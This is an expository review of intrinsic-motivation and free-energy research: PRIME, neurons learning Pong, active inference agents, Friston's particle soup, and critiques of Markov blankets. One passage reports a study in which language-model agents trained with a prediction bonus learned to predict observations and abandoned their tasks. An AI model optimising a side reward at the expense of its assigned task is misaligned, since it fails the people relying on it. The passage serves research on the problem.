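Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, avoid switching by using one reward for both kinds of environment. Their agent, PRIME, has flat preferences. Its target for an action $a$ in state $s$ is

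$$U(s,a) = I(\theta; S'|s,a) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(S'|s,a,\theta)\big].$$

The first term is the information the agent expects to gain about how its world works ($\theta$) from seeing the next state $S'$. The second penalises randomness that would remain even if the agent knew $\theta$. While there is something to learn, the agent explores. Afterwards only the penalty is left, so the agent prefers actions with predictable results. Furutanpey and Dustdar added this penalty, which isn't part of standard expected free energy.

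Each method was trained 15 times on small versions of the butterfly and maze worlds. The maze figures are the best success rate over any 20 consecutive episodes.

| Method | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in maze |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random agent | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| RND | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 0.79 |
| Trained on the task's reward | 4.11 | 0.93 |

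PRIME did well in both worlds, but so did RND, which has no term for avoiding noise. PRIME's success in the maze didn't last. By the end of training, it reached the exit in only 4 percent of episodes because it had nothing left to learn there. Furutanpey and Dustdar regard this as expected behaviour for an agent without preferences.

PRIME's skill at catching butterflies depends partly on how its designers chose to distinguish situations. The agent estimates information gain by counting how often it has taken an action in a given situation, and situations with different numbers of surviving butterflies are counted separately. Each catch therefore leads to situations that the agent treats as new. As in SMiRL, the description of the state partly determines what the agent seeks, as a preference would. Neither world contains anything that can kill the agent, so the experiment doesn't show whether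 PRIME would avoid death.

### A dark room for language models

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, independent researcher Wang (2026) reported a version of the dark-room problem in agents based on language models. Wang trained the agents on long tasks, such as those in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. The agents earned a reward for completing the task and a small bonus for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. In ALFWorld, agents that kept receiving the bonus under the standard training method learned to predict their observations almost perfectly but completed almost none of their tasks.

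Wang traces the collapse to the way the training method, GRPO, rescales rewards. GRPO has the agent make several attempts at a task, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts all fail and earn prediction bonuses of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the best attempt scores 1.34 after rescaling, and it would score the same if the bonuses were ten times smaller. When a whole group fails, the attempts differ mainly in their prediction bonuses, so the agent learns to pursue prediction at full strength however small the designer makes the bonus. Wang tried bonus weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the agent finished with a success rate of 1 percent or less each time.

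When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the agents did about as well as those without a prediction bonus. The single-author preprint needs replication, but this comparison is strong evidence that the division caused the collapse, because the collapse disappeared while the bonus stayed the same.

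## Simulated neurons that learn Pong without a goal

SMiRL agents learned to avoid failure where failure made their observations less predictable. In 2022, researchers used the same link between failure and unpredictability to train living neurons to play Pong. They could not offer rewards because nobody knows what a dish of neurons would find rewarding. But according to the free-energy principle, the neurons should act to avoid input they cannot predict, so the researchers made the game unpredictable whenever the neurons failed. A year later, several of the researchers helped build a simulated player to show how this kind of learning could happen without a preference for any outcome.

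### The neurons in the dish

In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) grew cortical cells from mouse embryos and human stem cells on chips with about 26,000 electrodes. They connected the cells to a simple version of Pong. The ball's position relative to the paddle determined which of eight electrodes stimulated the cells, and the pulses sped up from 4 to 40 per second as the ball approached. A program moved the paddle up or down depending on which of two other parts of the culture was more active.

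After a hit, all eight electrodes fired together at 100 pulses per second for a tenth of a second, and the game continued. After a miss, the electrodes fired at random places and times for four seconds. A four-second pause followed, and then the ball restarted in a random direction.

Kagan and colleagues analysed 399 sessions and compared the first five minutes of each with the next 15. The three main controls were chips without cells, a simulated paddle driven by random noise, and resting cultures that moved the paddle but received no signals. Only the mouse and human cultures that played the game had longer rallies in the later period, when they outperformed all three controls. The human cultures had started out worse than the chips without cells. In a further test, kidney cells, which aren't electrically active, showed no learning.

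The improvement did not clearly last from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to relearn the game each session. The 239 sessions with playing neurons came from only 20 cultures, so they provide less independent evidence than sessions from 239 different cultures would.

### What the neurons may have learned

Much of the published criticism concerned the word "sentience", which the original paper defines as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) discusses the widespread negative reaction from scientists and the reasons for it. In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023), Kagan, Razi and colleagues replied that they had used the word in a technical sense and had not meant to oversell their results. They accepted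 that their introduction had left out earlier work that Balci and colleagues identified. Kagan also told Scientific American that the cultures showed no signs of consciousness.

Another objection, from a post on the sceptics' site The NESS (2022), is that the neurons improved because predictable stimulation reinforced random firing that happened to move the paddle in the right direction. On this account, the stimulation after a hit works like a reward, and the neurons need not avoid surprise to improve.

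This is hard to rule out because the signals after hits and misses differed in more than predictability. The random pulses after a miss had twice the voltage of the others, which Kagan and colleagues thought might force cells to fire regardless of their state. They also noted that rapid firing can strengthen connections between neurons, so the burst after a hit might have stabilised the connections that had just produced the hit.

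Better play is also weak evidence of planning, since a non-living gel improved at Pong too. Strong (2024) connected the gel to a simulated version of the game in *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*. Cosmos' *Jelly plays Pong and gets better at with practice* reports that the gel became 10 percent better at hitting the ball. According to Physics World's *Electro-active material learns to play Pong*, the gel swells more slowly than it shrinks, so earlier stimulation affects how far its ions move later. Strong told ScienceAlert that the experiment had demonstrated memory in the gel but not yet learning.

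Later work examined how quickly the cultures learn. Khajehnejad, Razi and Habibollahi (2024) found in *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* that the cultures outperformed three deep reinforcement learning methods when all were limited to the amount of experience that real-time play provides. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) continued the comparison with both mouse and human cells. Faster learning would be compatible with either explanation, since neurons might respond quickly to reinforcement as well as to surprise.

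### A simulated player

In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023), Friston, Salvatori and colleagues simulated the experiment with a discrete active inference agent. The game takes place in a box of 5 by 6 squares, which the agent sees as 30 pixels, each on or off. The ball moves diagonally, one square per step. The paddle is one square wide and can move left, move right or stay still. If it misses the ball, all 30 pixels become random.

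The agent's model has 40 hidden states in a loop, each leading to the next with certainty. A second hidden variable changes with the agent's three actions. The designers supplied these transitions, but the agent has to learn A, which links the hidden states to the pixels. A starts with equal counts of 1/32, so the agent has not yet learned what any state looks like or that it controls a paddle.

The loop matches the rhythm of uninterrupted play in this box, although Friston and colleagues describe it only as "suitably long". If the paddle returns every ball and the ball turns at the edge squares without pausing, the ball's horizontal movement repeats every 8 steps and its vertical movement every 10, so its whole path repeats every 40. The designers had therefore supplied part of the solution, but not a preference for it.

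The agent missed the ball until step 150 of a 512-step run, then produced rallies of one to seven hits. When the designers made the box 8 squares wide and 4 high, learning took about twice as long and no rally exceeded four hits.

### Why return the ball?

Friston and colleagues attribute the rallies to ambiguity. As the agent learns A, it finds that the states in which the paddle misses produce unpredictable pixels. These states have high ambiguity, which raises their expected free energy, so the agent chooses moves that avoid them.

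The paper does not specify any preferences for this agent and says that nobody rewarded it for any behaviour or outcome, which suggests that C was flat. If so, ambiguity alone cannot explain why the agent returns the ball. Suppose the agent knows its hidden state and has finished learning A. A hit leads to a picture it can predict exactly, while a miss leads to 30 random pixels. With flat preferences, the scores for one step are

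$$G(\text{hit}) = \underbrace{30\ln 2}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{0}_{\text{ambiguity}} = 20.79, \qquad G(\text{miss}) = \underbrace{0}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{30\ln 2}_{\text{ambiguity}} = 20.79.$$

The two are equal. Random pixels are highly ambiguous, but they also match a flat preference distribution perfectly, so their risk is zero.

Uncertainty about the hidden state can break the tie. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be at either of two points in the loop, it might learn which is correct from a clear picture. It would gain 0.693 nats of information that way, but none from random pixels. The score for a hit falls to 20.10, and the agent favours returning the ball because this helps it keep track of the game. With the paper's softmax, which does not multiply $G$ by a precision, the hit becomes twice as probable as the miss. Even an agent with no idea where it was in the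 loop could gain at most $\ln 40 = 3.69$ nats this way.

This advantage should also fade. Each state in the loop leads to the next with certainty, so once the agent has worked out which state it is in, it should not lose track. Gaining information about A could even be a reason to miss, because the agent needs more observations to learn the odds for a random pixel than for one that is always on or always off.

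The published graphs show that the agent was most confident about its moves just before hits, so something in the program distinguished between the plans. An agent that minimised ambiguity and ignored risk would favour avoiding a miss by 20.79 nats, which would easily explain the behaviour. Friston and colleagues do not report runs with individual terms switched off, so it is unclear whether ambiguity, information gain or an unstated preference was responsible.

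### Adding an intended state

The simulation is part of a wider argument that distinguishes three kinds of behaviour. Friston and colleagues call behaviour reactive if a system responds to stimuli or maintains a set point without anticipating what it will sense as a result. Their examples include thermostats and reinforcement learning agents that look up the best action for each state. Sentient behaviour requires a model that predicts the sensory consequences of actions, and they think insects might behave this way. Intentional behaviour is directed at reaching a particular hidden state, perhaps many steps later. They suggest that mammals might behave intentionally but that a baby could not, because its model of the world is too imprecise.

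To produce intentional behaviour, they add inductive planning, the method that let a one-step pymdp agent reach a corner six moves away. It works backwards from the goal:

1. The designer marks one or more hidden states as intended.
2. The program finds every state from which some action leads to an intended state.
3. It then finds the states that lead to those, and repeats this until it reaches the agent's current state.
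4. It penalises any move to a state from which the agent could not reach the goal in the remaining number of steps.

The agent adds this penalty to the expected free energy of each move.

In the wider Pong box, the designers marked the states in which the paddle hits the ball. The agent produced rallies of four to six hits after about a minute of simulated time and played fluently after about three minutes. Friston and colleagues compare marking these states to telling a child what is expected of her. They say that the agent optimises no reward or cost, although the method works by assigning a high cost to moves that lead away from the goal.

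They suggest that the living cultures were sentient but not intentional, because they never played as fluently as the agent with intended states. This inference is weak, because a culture could have a goal and still play badly. The agent that planned without an intended state played badly in the wider box, but this shows only that such planning is one possible explanation for the cultures' poor play.

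#### The maze and the Tower of Hanoi

In a second test, the agent explored a maze of white and black squares for 256 steps, seeing only the colour of the square it was on. Curiosity led it to visit every square before revisiting any. The designers then chose a target location and made the agent prefer white squares to black ones, a preference they compare to avoiding an electric shock. When the preference was 1 nat, the agent took a short cut across a black square, but at 4 nats it took a route of about 20 steps that avoided black squares.

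With the stronger preference, the program removed moves onto black squares before it planned the route, which an ordinary penalty would not do. If the black squares had been fatal, an agent with the weaker preference might have died on its way to the target. To prevent this, its designers would have had to set the penalty high enough for the program to treat the black squares as a barrier.

The Tower of Hanoi test compared agents with and without inductive planning. The puzzle had four balls on three towers, with 360 possible arrangements. Each agent attempted the same 100 problems and had 12 moves for each. The agent without inductive planning solved only problems that required four moves or fewer, while the other solved all 100, including some that required eight or more. Both looked one step ahead, but the agent with inductive planning could also work backwards through as many as 64 moves.

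The designers gave both agents a goal. The first agent's goal was a preference over what it would see, so arrangements that looked similar to the target scored better. The second agent's goal was an intended hidden state. The comparison therefore shows how much more effective a goal can be when the program works backwards from it, but not what an agent does without a goal.

Inductive planning can also make instrumental persistence more reliable. If the designer of the one-step agent in the corridor had marked cue 1 as the intended state, the program would have penalised the switch, because no path leads from "off" to cue 1. Marking "off" instead would have guided the agent to the switch from anywhere in the model. Friston and colleagues note that designers usually write intended states by hand, although an agent can learn them.

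### If a miss led to silence

The Pong agent without intended states comes closest to persisting without encoded preferences, since its designers did not program it to prefer hits. But they chose to make misses produce noise. If they had instead made the pixels random after hits and predictable after misses, an agent that avoids ambiguity should have learned to dodge the ball.

Friston and colleagues did not report a run with predictable silence, in which every miss would turn the screen blank and the ball would then restart in the same place and direction. Such a run would help show which part of the objective matters. An agent that avoided only ambiguity would have no reason to return the ball, because a blank screen is as unambiguous as a clear picture of the game. An agent that sought information about its hidden state would still prefer the picture, because a blank screen reveals as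 little about that state as noise does.

Kagan and colleagues tested something similar in living cultures, in a further 486 sessions.

| Condition | After a hit | After a miss | Rallies over the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Predictable burst | Random pulses, then a random restart | Significantly longer |
| Silent | No burst | Silence, then a random restart | No significant increase |
| No feedback | No burst | Ball bounces back and play continues | No significant increase |

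The Silent cultures did not improve significantly during a session, which is what one would expect if the random pulses drove the learning. However, they finished with longer rallies than the cultures without feedback. Kagan and colleagues point out that a miss in the Silent condition still had one unpredictable consequence, the direction the ball took when it restarted.

In this condition, the researchers removed both the burst after hits and the noise after misses, so it does not isolate the effect of predictability. The cells may have failed to improve because they had less surprise to avoid or because nothing reinforced their successes. The No feedback condition has the same problem. The ball's path stayed predictable after a miss and the culture received no reinforcement, so neither explanation predicts improvement. A cleaner test would keep the burst after hits and restart the ball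 identically after each silence.

The electrical recordings complicate the explanation further. Kagan and colleagues used the entropy of the neurons' activity as a rough measure of their surprise. Entropy rose after the random pulses, as they had predicted, but entropy relative to the number of spikes was even higher after silence. If this measure captures what the cells avoid, they should have learned at least as much from silence as from noise. Kagan and colleagues describe their results as supportive but not conclusive, and suggest that minimising average surprise may be too simple an account of adaptive behaviour.

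The environment contained the experimenters' standard of success, though it is fair to say that they supplied only that environment and left the neurons to learn by organising themselves. Kagan and colleagues call the result "externally defined goal-directed behavior".

The cells' survival also did not depend on how long they kept a rally going. In pilot tests, they did not tolerate sessions longer than an hour and a half, probably because heat increased evaporation and changed the liquid around them. The researchers kept the cultures alive by limiting the sessions, controlling the incubator and replacing half of the growth medium every two days.

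## Simulated particles that persist without an agent design

The simulated Pong player had no stated preference for hits, but its designers still gave it a generative model and a way to compare moves. Ten years earlier, in *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) had tried to show that a system can persist without either. He simulated a cloud of particles that obey a few simple forces and argued that a cluster of them behaves as though it were working to hold itself together.

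According to an older version of the free-energy argument, systems that don't minimise free energy cannot exist, because their states would disperse. Friston thought this somewhat tautological and turned it around, arguing that any system that exists will appear to minimise free energy. His claim covers systems that have a boundary and are "ergodic", meaning that the share of time a system spends in each state settles to a fixed probability. If persistence follows from such general conditions, an engineer might hope to find what produces it and build that into a machine.

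### A soup of 128 particles

Friston's "primordial soup" simulation has 128 particles, which he compares to large molecules, moving on a plane. Besides a position and a velocity, each particle has three numbers that represent its chemical or electrical state. These numbers follow the Lorenz equations, which also produced the chaotic loops that one of his earlier agents learned to trace. Each particle's state changes at its own speed, but the average state of all particles within a distance of 1 influences it, so neighbours can synchronise.

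Four forces govern how the particles move:

- a strong repulsion at close range, which weakens with the square of the distance
- a weaker force that attracts two particles if their chemical states agree and repels them otherwise
- friction
- a pull on every particle towards the centre of the plane.

Random noise jostles the particles throughout the simulation. Friston also chose a third of them at random and stopped them from influencing the chemistry of the others.

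These rules determine whether the cloud lasts, although none of them refers to a body, a boundary or survival. The central pull keeps the particles close enough to interact. Without it, repulsion and noise would presumably scatter them. With some settings the particles behaved like a gas, with others they formed something like a crystal, and with a few they collided so violently that the cloud never settled. With most settings, according to Friston, the cloud settled after about 1,000 simulated seconds.

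### Finding the boundary

A Markov blanket is a set of states that statistically separates an inside from an outside. Once the state of the blanket is known, the inside provides no further information about the outside. A cell membrane is the usual example. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, which the outside influences, and active states, which influence the outside but are not directly influenced by it. He thinks a candle flame cannot have a blanket, because gas flow destroys any pattern at its surface almost immediately.

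Nobody labelled the particles as inside or outside in advance. Friston looked for a boundary after 2,048 simulated seconds, in four steps:

1. He made a table $L$ of which particles had been close enough to influence which others during the last 256 seconds.
2. From this he calculated $M = L + L^\top + L^\top L$, which links each particle to those it influences, those that influence it, and those that influence the same particles as it does.
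3. He used the main eigenvector of $M$ to score how densely connected each particle was, and defined the eight with the highest scores as internal.
4. The other particles that $M$ linked to these eight became the blanket, and the rest were external.

The eight internal particles formed a small loop surrounded by the blanket. Within the blanket, the active particles supported the sensory ones, which Friston compares to a cell's skeleton holding up its membrane. His later tests covered 82 external particles, so most of the cloud lay outside the blanket, leaving 38 particles for the blanket itself. He calls the closeness of the internal particles unsurprising because the links in the table depend on distance.

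Friston chose the number eight and the period of 256 seconds. A different number would have picked out a different "organism" in the same cloud. He accepts that one system can have many blankets, as an animal's boundary encloses those of its organs and cells. He suggests that the blankets of living things may be the ones whose states vary least, but adds that this can't be the whole answer, since a petrified stone also varies very little.

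### What the inside reveals about the outside

If the internal particles represent their surroundings, it should be possible to predict external events from their activity. Friston summarised the chemical activity of the eight internal particles as 32 patterns and used these to predict how each external particle moved over the last 512 seconds. For comparison, he repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time, which destroys any real connection. Five of the 82 external particles gave a stronger result than any did in the reversed data. The most predictable external particle was the furthest from the internal particles.

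Friston puts the probability of getting five such results by chance at 0.00052. The binomial formula gives 0.0034 for five or more results, and 0.00052 for six or more. Both figures assume the particles are independent, but the particles push and pull on each other. The connection is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published figure suggests.

The connection is also modest. The patterns covered 16 seconds on either side of each moment, so a "prediction" could draw on internal activity that came after the event. Friston asks whether the internal particles anticipate external events or cause them. He compares the cloud to Christiaan Huygens's pendulum clocks, which synchronized because each slightly moved the beam supporting them both. One can tell the time on one clock by looking at the other, but neither clock does anything to keep itself running.

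### A boundary at steady state

The soup is too complicated for anyone to calculate its long-run behaviour exactly. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, analyse a simpler case in which one can check each step. The state of their world, $x$, consists of external variables $\eta$, sensory variables $s$, active variables $a$ and internal variables $\mu$. In the linear version it changes according to

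$$dx_t = -(\Gamma + Q)\,\Pi\, x_t\,dt + \varsigma\, dW_t.$$

The last term is random noise. The term with $\Gamma$, which is half the covariance of the noise, pulls the variables back towards their average of zero, and the term with $Q$ makes them circulate around that average. The noise and the pull balance in a steady state, a Gaussian distribution $p(x)$ that stays the same over time. $\Pi$ is the inverse of this distribution's covariance matrix. The sensory and active variables form a Markov blanket if the entries of $\Pi$ that link $\eta$ and $\mu$ are zero.

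Beliefs enter as an interpretation of the internal variables. For any state of the blanket, one can calculate the average external state and the average internal state that go with it. Under fairly mild conditions, a function $\sigma$ converts the second into the first. One can then treat each internal state $\mu$ as if it encoded a belief $q_\mu(\eta)$, a Gaussian centred on $\sigma(\mu)$. The free energy is

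$$F(s,a,\mu) = D_{KL}\big[q_\mu(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta|s,a)\big] - \ln p(s,a,\mu),$$

and the main result about action is

$$F(s_t, a_t, \mu_t) \;\geq\; F(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t, \boldsymbol{\mu}_t), \qquad \mathbf{a}_t = \mathbb{E}[a_t\,|\,s_t].$$

The bold letters stand for averages. For a given sensory state, no combination of active and internal states has a lower free energy than the average active and internal states. Da Costa and colleagues conclude that the average active states perform active inference.

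The divergence is zero when the encoded belief matches the true distribution, which happens at the average internal state. The remaining term is lowest at the Gaussian's mean, where the density is highest. The inequality therefore means only that, in a Gaussian steady state, the average action is also the most probable one.

Knowing that an action minimises free energy tells us little about what the action achieves. Suppose a system has one sensory and one active variable, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is −0.8. When the sensory variable is at 2, the average action is −1.6, which looks like an effort to cancel the disturbance. An action of zero would have a free energy at least 3.56 nats higher. If the correlation is +0.8 instead, the average action is +1.6, in the same direction as the disturbance, and it minimises free energy just as well. This is because the two systems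 have different steady states, and the inequality evaluates each system relative to its own.

### Why there is no term to copy

This argument depends mainly on its starting assumption, that $x_t$ has the distribution $p$ at every time $t$. Da Costa and colleagues explain that this means the system's overall configuration persists. They then show that the active and internal variables respond to disturbances in a way that maintains the steady state, "which we interpret as the agent's preferences or goal". Persistence is thus a premise, and the preferences describe the states that the system already occupies.

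Preferences defined by a steady state need not be ones that an engineer would want. Suppose a robot's battery is flat 99 percent of the time because somebody recharges it only occasionally. Relative to this steady state, a flat battery has a surprise of 0.01 nats and a charged one 4.6 nats. The robot therefore "prefers" a flat battery, but only in the sense that a flat battery has lower surprise.

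Permanent death makes the problem worse. If a machine has a 1 percent chance of breaking down at each step and nobody repairs it, the chance that it still works after 500 steps is about 0.7 percent. Its only steady state is the broken one, which has probability 1 and therefore zero surprise. Friston acknowledges a version of this point. He says that real organisms are only "locally ergodic", that they cannot endure indefinitely, and that the description applies over a limited period, which for an animal is its lifetime. But restricting the analysis to the time when the system is alive means deciding beforehand that being alive is what counts.

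An engineer could measure the steady state of an existing machine, which reveals what the machine already does, or choose a steady state for a new machine to aim at, which is a way of writing C. The new machine may not reach the chosen steady state, because $p$ also covers the external variables and the engineer controls only the machine.

The comparison with control engineering leads to the same conclusion. Da Costa and colleagues show that the average active states behave like a PID controller, the standard device for holding a quantity such as temperature at a target. They say that more than 90 percent of controllers in engineered systems are PID controllers or close relatives. The target in their equations is zero, but they note that it could be set to any other value by moving the origin. In a heating system, someone has to choose the target temperature.

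Defenders of the free energy principle can reply that nobody expects a law of physics to supply goals. Friston and colleagues, in their 2022 introduction, call the principle "(almost) tautological", but compare it to the principle of least action, which they say provides what is needed to simulate a particular throw of a ball. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) repeats the comparison. This is a reasonable defence of the principle as a description, but a designer can simulate a throw only after specifying the ball and its starting speed. The corresponding input for an agent is the set of states it should keep returning to.

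In 2013, Friston acknowledged that the apparent homoeostasis of his systems is "as illusory as the free energy minimization upon which it rests". He also said that he had treated inference as emerging from self-organisation, without considering the nature of the prior beliefs behind it.

### Is the mathematics right?

Several researchers have disputed the mathematical claims described so far. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) point out in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* that the literature contains two definitions of a Markov blanket. One requires that the inside and the outside never influence each other directly, while the other requires that they be statistically independent once the state of the blanket is known. They constructed linear systems with four variables that satisfy either definition without the other.

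Friston identified the boundary in the soup by checking which particles had come close enough to interact, and argued that short-range forces make distant particles conditionally independent. The counterexamples show that this doesn't follow in general, because influences can circulate between inside and outside and leave a statistical connection that the blanket doesn't account for.

Biehl and colleagues also found a counterexample to the 2013 paper's central claim that one can always describe the movement of the internal and active states as minimising a free energy based on beliefs that the internal states encode. In some systems no suitable beliefs exist, and in others they can differ from the correct Bayesian answer by any amount. The original proof assumed that a divergence must be zero once it stops changing, but it can stay constant at a large value.

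Newer versions of the theory, including that of Da Costa and colleagues, avoid this counterexample by assigning beliefs to the average or most likely internal state. Biehl and colleagues regard this as a different proposal, outside the scope of their technical critique. But because the most likely internal state is a function of the blanket alone, they find it unclear why one should attribute the beliefs to the inside of the system instead of to its boundary.

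Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020). Da Costa and colleagues cite both the critique and the reply, and accept that a statistical blanket does not rule out direct influence between inside and outside. In their three-variable example, the external and internal variables influence each other directly, more strongly than either responds to the blanket, although the statistical condition holds exactly.

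*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) shows that in linear systems with weak connections, the simplest that could qualify, the theory's conditions hold only for a narrow range of settings. The influences between the inside, the boundary and the outside have to be symmetric, but those between living things and their surroundings usually aren't. The soup is asymmetric too, since a third of its particles receive chemical influence without exerting any, but these calculations don't cover it because it is nonlinear.

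Aguilera and colleagues also object to how the theory uses averages. It calculates the average direction in which a system moves from a given blanket state, then treats this as the way the average state changes. At the bottom of its swing, for example, a pendulum moves left half the time and right half the time, so its average velocity there is zero even though it is moving at its fastest. Predicting where it will go next requires knowing where it came from. In the weakly connected systems that satisfied the theory's conditions, they found that the average movement was zero to a first approximation while the actual change was not.

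Some proponents had already weakened their claim to say that systems perform inference only on average. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that organisms maximise their evolutionary fitness on average, from which we can learn little about what a particular animal will do. The inequality for expected active states still holds despite their objection, because it compares possible states at a single moment and doesn't predict the next one. For the same reason, it is of limited use for predicting how a system will respond to a threat.

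Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, welcomed the critique but argued that it misinterprets surprise and variational free energy, especially where each reaches its minimum. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, considered two of the disputed points and found the critique's derivations largely correct but not fatal to the principle. He accepted that the state-based version of the principle is inappropriate for certain simple systems, but conjectured that a version based on whole paths through time would restore its explanatory power. Such a version would presumably assign high probability to the histories a system tends to have, so a designer would still have to decide which histories a new machine should have.

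The dispute has little effect on the agents that people build. Biehl and colleagues say their critique does not apply to approaches that assume from the start that an agent minimises expected free energy. A pymdp agent, for example, acts on the preferences specified in its C whether or not the 2013 proof is sound.

### Real boundaries and useful ones

Philosophers have questioned what a Markov blanket is, apart from whether the proofs work. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes "Pearl blankets" from "Friston blankets". A Pearl blanket, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a tool for simplifying calculations in a statistical model. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and its environment. The paper argues that the empirical literature supports the first kind, which can support few philosophical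 conclusions, while the second needs strong theoretical assumptions. In a summary of the same title, co-author Baltieri (2021) says that conclusions about what exists require additional metaphysical premises.

In Friston's simulated soup, the eight internal particles are the inside of a Pearl blanket, whose boundary he drew using a sensible procedure and a number he picked. Calling them a thing that maintains itself requires a reason to prefer that boundary to all the others one could draw. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, make the stronger claim that any living system has a Markov blanket and that living boundaries are nested and self-sustaining. Even if this is true, it doesn't follow that anything with a blanket is alive or sustains itself.

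In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) agree that one shouldn't draw conclusions about reality from a modelling tool, but they object to a sharp division between realist and instrumental readings of Markov blankets and propose a continuum. A cell membrane, which keeps its place while its contents change, would plausibly be closer to the realist end than a line around eight particles.

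### Damage and repair

To test whether the system in the soup maintained itself, Friston damaged it by stopping selected particles from influencing the chemistry of their neighbours. These particles still responded to their neighbours, and all the forces on their movement remained. He then ran the simulation for another 512 seconds.

| Particles cut off | What happened |
|---|---|
| None | The internal particles and the blanket kept their arrangement |
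| Active | They soon left the interior, and sensory particles moved in and disrupted the internal ones |
| Sensory | They drifted into the surroundings, with similar disruption |
| Internal | They moved rapidly through the blanket and beyond it |

In each damaged run, the boundary disintegrated and the remaining particles did not rebuild it. Friston presents these results as evidence of autopoiesis, since the structure survives only while its parts interact normally. But the forces he chose explain the results, because particles attract each other only while their chemical states agree, and cutting off their influence makes that agreement harder to maintain. In the undamaged cloud, particles whose influence was cut off had already ended up at the edge. The collapse therefore doesn't show that the structure was maintaining itself on purpose.

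The cloud did stay together through smaller disruptions. Every few hundred seconds, two particles came too close together and the repulsion threw them out to the edge. The cloud held partly because Friston had written a central pull into the equations to keep the particles in one place.

Da Costa and colleagues show recovery from a disturbance more directly. They started a six-variable system in an improbable sensory state. The active variable rose and fell against the sensory one, with a slight delay, until both returned to around zero. Free energy fell overall, though not at every step. The system appears to protect itself because its linear equations pull it back from any starting point. Its designers had therefore provided for every disturbance of this kind in advance.

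Damage to the equations themselves changes the steady state that defines the system's "preference". Suppose a spring holds a single variable near zero against random noise, with a variance of 1. If damage reduces the spring to a tenth of its strength, the variance rises to 10. Once the system settles into its new steady state, the surprise of a value of 3 falls from 5.4 nats to 2.5. The free-energy description then fits the damaged system as well as it fitted the intact one. Nothing in the equations favours restoring the spring, because the old steady state no longer exists.

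A stronger test would keep the same rules, delete several blanket particles from the soup, and record whether others moved into the gap and took over their role. Since any crowd of particles tends to fill a hole, the experimenter should also repeat the test without the central pull and compare the result with a cloud that has no blanket. The 2013 paper doesn't describe such a run.

*On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* examines how a larger boundary could form from parts that each have their own blanket, as when similar cells arrange themselves into an organ. It seeks the minimal set of prior beliefs that such a system must express. If the parts need particular beliefs to assemble, anyone building such a system must supply those beliefs or set up a process that produces them.
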